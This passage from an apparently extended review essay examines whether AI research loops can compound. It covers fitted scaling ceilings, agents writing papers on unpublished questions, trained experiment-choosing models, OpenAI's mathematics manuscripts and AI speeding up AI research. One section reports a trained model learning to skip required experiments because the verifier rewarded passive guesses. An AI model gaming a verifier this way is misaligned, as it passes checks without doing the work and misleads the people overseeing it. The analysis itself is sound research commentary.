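where C is the number of attempts, R₀ the starting share, A the ceiling, C_mid the number of attempts needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B the steepness. If B is 1, three times C_mid gets three quarters of the way to the ceiling and nine times gets 90%. The later gains therefore cost far more attempts than the early ones.

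The fitted ceiling was 67.1% for the full system, 65.5% without the guide and about 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The fits vary by about 1.1 points, so the guide's 1.6-point advantage is uncertain. The full system's lead of about 7 points over ordinary reinforcement learning is more convincing. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. After 6.3 million attempts, the full system had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but the larger model had only four attempts per problem, while the full system had practised on the same problems for many rounds.

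The fitted curve always has a ceiling, and no system can solve more than 100% of a fixed list of problems, so the ceilings don't prove that progress must stop. They are mainly useful for comparing methods. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used the same kind of curve in a large study of reinforcement learning on language models. They found that some design choices raise the ceiling, while others mostly change how quickly a run approaches it. CISPO had one of the highest ceilings in their tests but did worst in Bailey and colleagues' comparison, so a ceiling found in one setting may not hold in another.

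### Which limits need outside information

In formal mathematics, a system may be able to postpone the decline for a long time without new data. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, represent theorems as points in a network that links theorems of similar meaning. They prove that if the network is well connected, a system that moves at random from known theorems to neighbouring ones can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. At 10% growth per round, 100 theorems would become about 1.4 million after 100 rounds. The result covers only the number of theorems, most of which could be trivial, so Chen and Li also propose a way to measure and increase the diversity of the theorems a system invents.

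Better methods may also remove the losses caused by small samples, useless invented problems, unstable training and declining plasticity. In each case, the verifier can still supply information, but the model fails to use it or loses what it has learned. Researchers could test a stalled loop for this problem by training a fresh copy of the base model on all the successes so far. If the copy makes new discoveries with the same verifier and problems, the old model was damaged. If it stalls at the same point, damage is a less likely explanation.

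No training method can make up for a missing measurement. More rounds can't correct the errors of a simulator or a majority vote unless something else in the training reveals them. In medicine or materials science, the measurements needed to choose between two good theories may not be in any dataset yet. In that case, the loop can continue only as fast as people run the experiments.

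## How far automated research gets on open questions

Somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) observe in *Discovery Foundation Models* that people have already chosen the question, the variables and the measure of success for most AI systems for science. Such a system can search thoroughly and still fail. For example, if two theories predict the same reading on the available instrument, more readings won't distinguish between them, and the researcher needs a different instrument.

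Claims that AI can do research therefore depend on who chose the problem and who checked the answer. For a discovery loop, it also matters whether anyone used the answer to train the model or to reach a further result.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and the open web. Each had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and researchers who had written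 the original papers graded the results.

People chose the questions, and the agents decided almost everything else. Nobody retrained the model on its results, so the study tests only the judgement that a discovery loop would need.

The agents managed the engineering, repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they committed to a direction too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

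Small experiments were part of the problem. Suppose an idea is right, but a small test detects its effect only 30% of the time. An agent that gives up after one failed test discards the idea 70% of the time, compared with 34% for an agent that allows three independent tests. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so weak tests eliminated the most interesting ideas first.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could consult AI reviewers, which raised some of the same objections that human graders raised later. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may judge research better than the agents produce it, a gap that reinforcement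 learning could exploit. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. A system that writes an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail on both questions about half the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which may have biased them. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that they had found no answer. A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

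The logs are more informative than the grades because the same mistakes recurred. When the team repeated the table-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, that agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Both models now have successors, so the result describes agents of mid-2026.

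### Training a model to choose experiments

Models might learn this kind of judgement from practice. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of artificial research problems in which an agent chooses experiments, reads the results and commits to an answer. In one family, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent may run five tests to find it. Each test shows whether a chosen set of samples includes the contaminated one. Five yes-or-no results can distinguish 2^5 = 32 cases, so the agent is guaranteed to identify the sample only if every test halves the remaining candidates. Other families hide a fault in a circuit, a set of chemical reactions or a network of causes.

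People designed the problem families, a generator produced the problems, and a program checked every answer against the hidden truth. Lorup included a difficulty level only if a scripted solver that reasons from the evidence succeeded at least 75% of the time. The success rates of scripts that guessed or followed a fixed habit had to stay below much lower limits.

Lorup then used expert iteration to train a 9-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts. After three rounds on twelve families, Lorup ran four more rounds on a wider range of problems and added some successful attempts by stronger models. Three families stayed out of training altogether:

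| Model | Success on twelve trained families | Success on three held-out families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| After three rounds on its own successes | 0.103 | 0.065 |
| After four broader rounds | 0.148 | 0.167 |

The first three rounds, which come closest to a discovery loop, achieved little. Most of the improvement came after Lorup widened the practice and brought in the stronger models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

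Lorup's main comparison covers fifteen families, including the three held-out ones. The model improved in all ten families where it had at least one success at the start, but gained at most one success in each of the other five. As in STaR, the model has no examples to retrain on from a family where it never succeeds. In one of those five families, it learned to solve three quarters of the introductory problems but none at the levels used for testing.

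Part of the gain came from better formatting. The largest improvement, from 0.326 to 0.804, was on the contaminated-sample problems, where the starting model had ended 59% of its attempts with replies that contained no legal action. The other trained families improved by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

The held-out result is encouraging but uncertain. Two of the three families improved and the third stayed at zero, so the average could easily be different with another three families. All three held-out families were also closely related to families in the training set. A 27-billion-parameter model trained only on its own successes, for two rounds, raised its score on the same held-out families from 0.394 to 0.514, with the same uncertainty. It showed no clear gain on the families it had trained on.

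Training can also teach a model to skip the experiment. In the family about causes, some questions call for an intervention, in which the agent changes one thing and observes what follows. Before training, the model answered 5 of 23 such questions from passive observation alone. After training, it did so on 19 of 24, while its success in the family hardly changed. Passive estimates sometimes fall within the permitted error, and the verifier rewarded them when they did. Lorup recommends keeping only successes in which the agent ran the relevant experiment.

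Reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures, did much better on a separate set of laboratory problems. The agent had to assess a claimed treatment effect, then design and analyse a replication. Success on new problems of this kind rose from 0.221 to 0.721 in one training run. The improvement did not carry over to a different kind of laboratory task, comparing two measuring methods, where the same model went from 0.141 to 0.125. When a third of the practice consisted of method comparisons, success on those reached 0.328, but success on replications reached only 0.583.

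### Carrying earlier results forward

Some of Lorup's problems directly test whether an agent can build on its own findings. In these "campaigns", the agent answers a series of questions about one hidden system, and later answers depend on earlier ones. In the longer campaigns, the agent sees only its recent measurements, so it must use a notebook to record anything it will need later. The budget is too small to repeat earlier experiments.

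GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the study, solved 8 of 14 eight-stage campaigns, compared with 13 for the scripted solver. It solved only 1 of 8 longer campaigns that required finding counterfeit coins in 20 successive batches, while the scripted solver solved all 8. But when Lorup made single questions more complicated instead of lengthening the campaign, the model solved 7 or 8 out of 8.

The samples are small, but in 29 of 32 failed long campaigns reviewed, the model left space in its notebook unused, then spent its budget trying to recover facts it had lost. Its main weakness here was judging which results would matter later. A discovery loop needs the same judgment to choose which stepping stones to keep.

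Kirgis and colleagues cite related evidence from the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that frontier models could keep notes on the lessons they learned from a complex board game but had not improved after 30 trials. This fits Byrnes's view that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights, though better note-taking might also have helped.

Yang and his co-authors describe a more successful case, a drug-discovery system called GALILEO. It proposes peptides (short chains of amino acids), which robots and people make and test in a laboratory. Over five rounds, the measurements changed the next designs and led to a general design rule for later use. However, the researchers are promoting their own programme, and five rounds can't show whether the gains would last.

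### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The strongest evidence that AI can answer open questions comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and the model was given about 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each group answers one problem, which is only roughly true, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems.

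OpenAI gave the model its problems and decided which results were significant enough to publish, but it isn't clear who came up with all of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model itself, not anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do more than the problem-writing systems described earlier, which mostly produced exercises.

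The checking is incomplete, since only about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Even a Lean proof leaves room for doubt about what it proves. OpenAI earlier claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

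The remaining manuscripts depend on human readers to check them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later report credits outside experts. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the 722 papers, because nobody could have checked them all in a day.

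Specialists' first impressions were mixed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

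The release demonstrates exploration and partial checking on a very large scale, but it is unknown whether OpenAI trained the model on its own proofs. Proofs that pass Lean would make good training data. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports the company's September claim that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems "in less than a month of training". That could mean that the model learned from its own discoveries, or only that its ability rose quickly during ordinary training.

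Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Outsiders could then give the same list to successive versions of the model and see whether each one solved problems that the previous one had not.

### New ideas or new combinations

Some mathematicians already regard the results as major discoveries. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is much stronger: it says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the weaker result would immediately earn a Fields Medal. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts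 From An Unreleased Model* reports that this was one of the few results that did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure, and that people edited the text to make it readable.

Others question how much of the insight is new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results on problems that, according to the company, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

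The complaint that models only recombine known ideas is partly about credit, since people also make discoveries that way. A proof can be new and important even if every idea in it is old. But if models can only recombine what people have written, human ideas may limit how far a system can get by exploring and retraining on its successes. Sun and colleagues' small model had this limitation. It learned to combine skills it had practised but almost never handled a qualitatively different kind of motion.

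A system could still recombine existing ideas for a long time. A thousand ideas form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most combinations will be useless, but each useful one can be combined with the original ideas, which adds about a thousand new pairs. Small results can therefore add up to large ones if the system can recognise and reuse the useful ones.

There are some signs in mathematics that a model's results can lead to further results. In May, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts depended on a construction in the third, so the model's results were building on each other, but the sign error spread to all three. Byrnes expects mistakes to spread in much the same way when a model reasons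 from its own conclusions.

The Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a needle needs to point in every direction, is a possible third example. The October collection included a claimed proof for four dimensions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof for any number of dimensions. The model may have built on the four-dimensional proof, or it may have found the general proof independently. OpenAI could test this by giving the model the general problem with and without the four-dimensional proof, using the same amount of compute each time.

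Most of the results appear to be separate successes rather than results that build on one another. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt. It has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompts included earlier results. Sutherland advises treating claims about solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

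People may also struggle to build on proofs that they can't follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Another model might still be able to use such a paper, but people would then find it harder to notice a mistake in the paper or in work built on it.

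Mathematicians are quickly adopting AI in ordinary research. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some of the increase may reflect greater openness about AI use, and the figures don't show how often one AI result led to another.

### AI research that speeds up AI research

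Compounding would be most powerful in AI research, because a better training method could improve the system that discovered it. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents have beaten human researchers at improving a single score. In one, agents sped up the training of a small language model beyond the human record used for comparison. In an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues on a similar task, people remained far ahead. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a group of agents working in parallel, looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and also did better than people in a limited comparison.

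In both projects, people chose the problem and the answer was scored automatically. AIDE2 comes closer to a loop because it improves an automated experimenter's tools and instructions and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, it improves the software around a language model.

AI companies also present their own work as evidence. In its June 2026 post "When AI Builds Itself", Anthropic cited Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions. A language model judged that success, so the trend could partly reflect the judge's biases. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the release doesn't mention this contribution. If the claim is accurate, one model did help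 train another, but people still chose the project. The time saved also depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

Speeding up only part of research has a limited effect. A 2026 report by Cunningham and colleagues for the Elasticity Institute, which Kirgis and colleagues discuss, separates broad AI capabilities from narrow ones and considers what happens if only the narrow ones speed up. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time, and choosing and interpreting experiments takes 40%. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 46% of its original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

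The limit depends on how much AI progress needs open-ended judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this progress may come mostly from work on well-defined targets, where agents already do well. In that case, their agents' failure to write a good paper would be weak evidence about the speed of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues call for more data on the full range of abilities that AI research requires.

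A one-off speed-up also differs from one that leads to further speed-ups. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is r times as large. If r is less than 1, gains that start at 1% eventually add up to 1/(1 − r)%, which is 2% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the gains never shrink. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training 1% faster, but this first gain isn't enough to estimate r. To do that, a company would have to measure how much faster the improved model finds the next improvement with the same staff and the same amount of computing. Neither Claude's success in coding sessions nor the weeks that GPT-5.6 Sol saved measures that.
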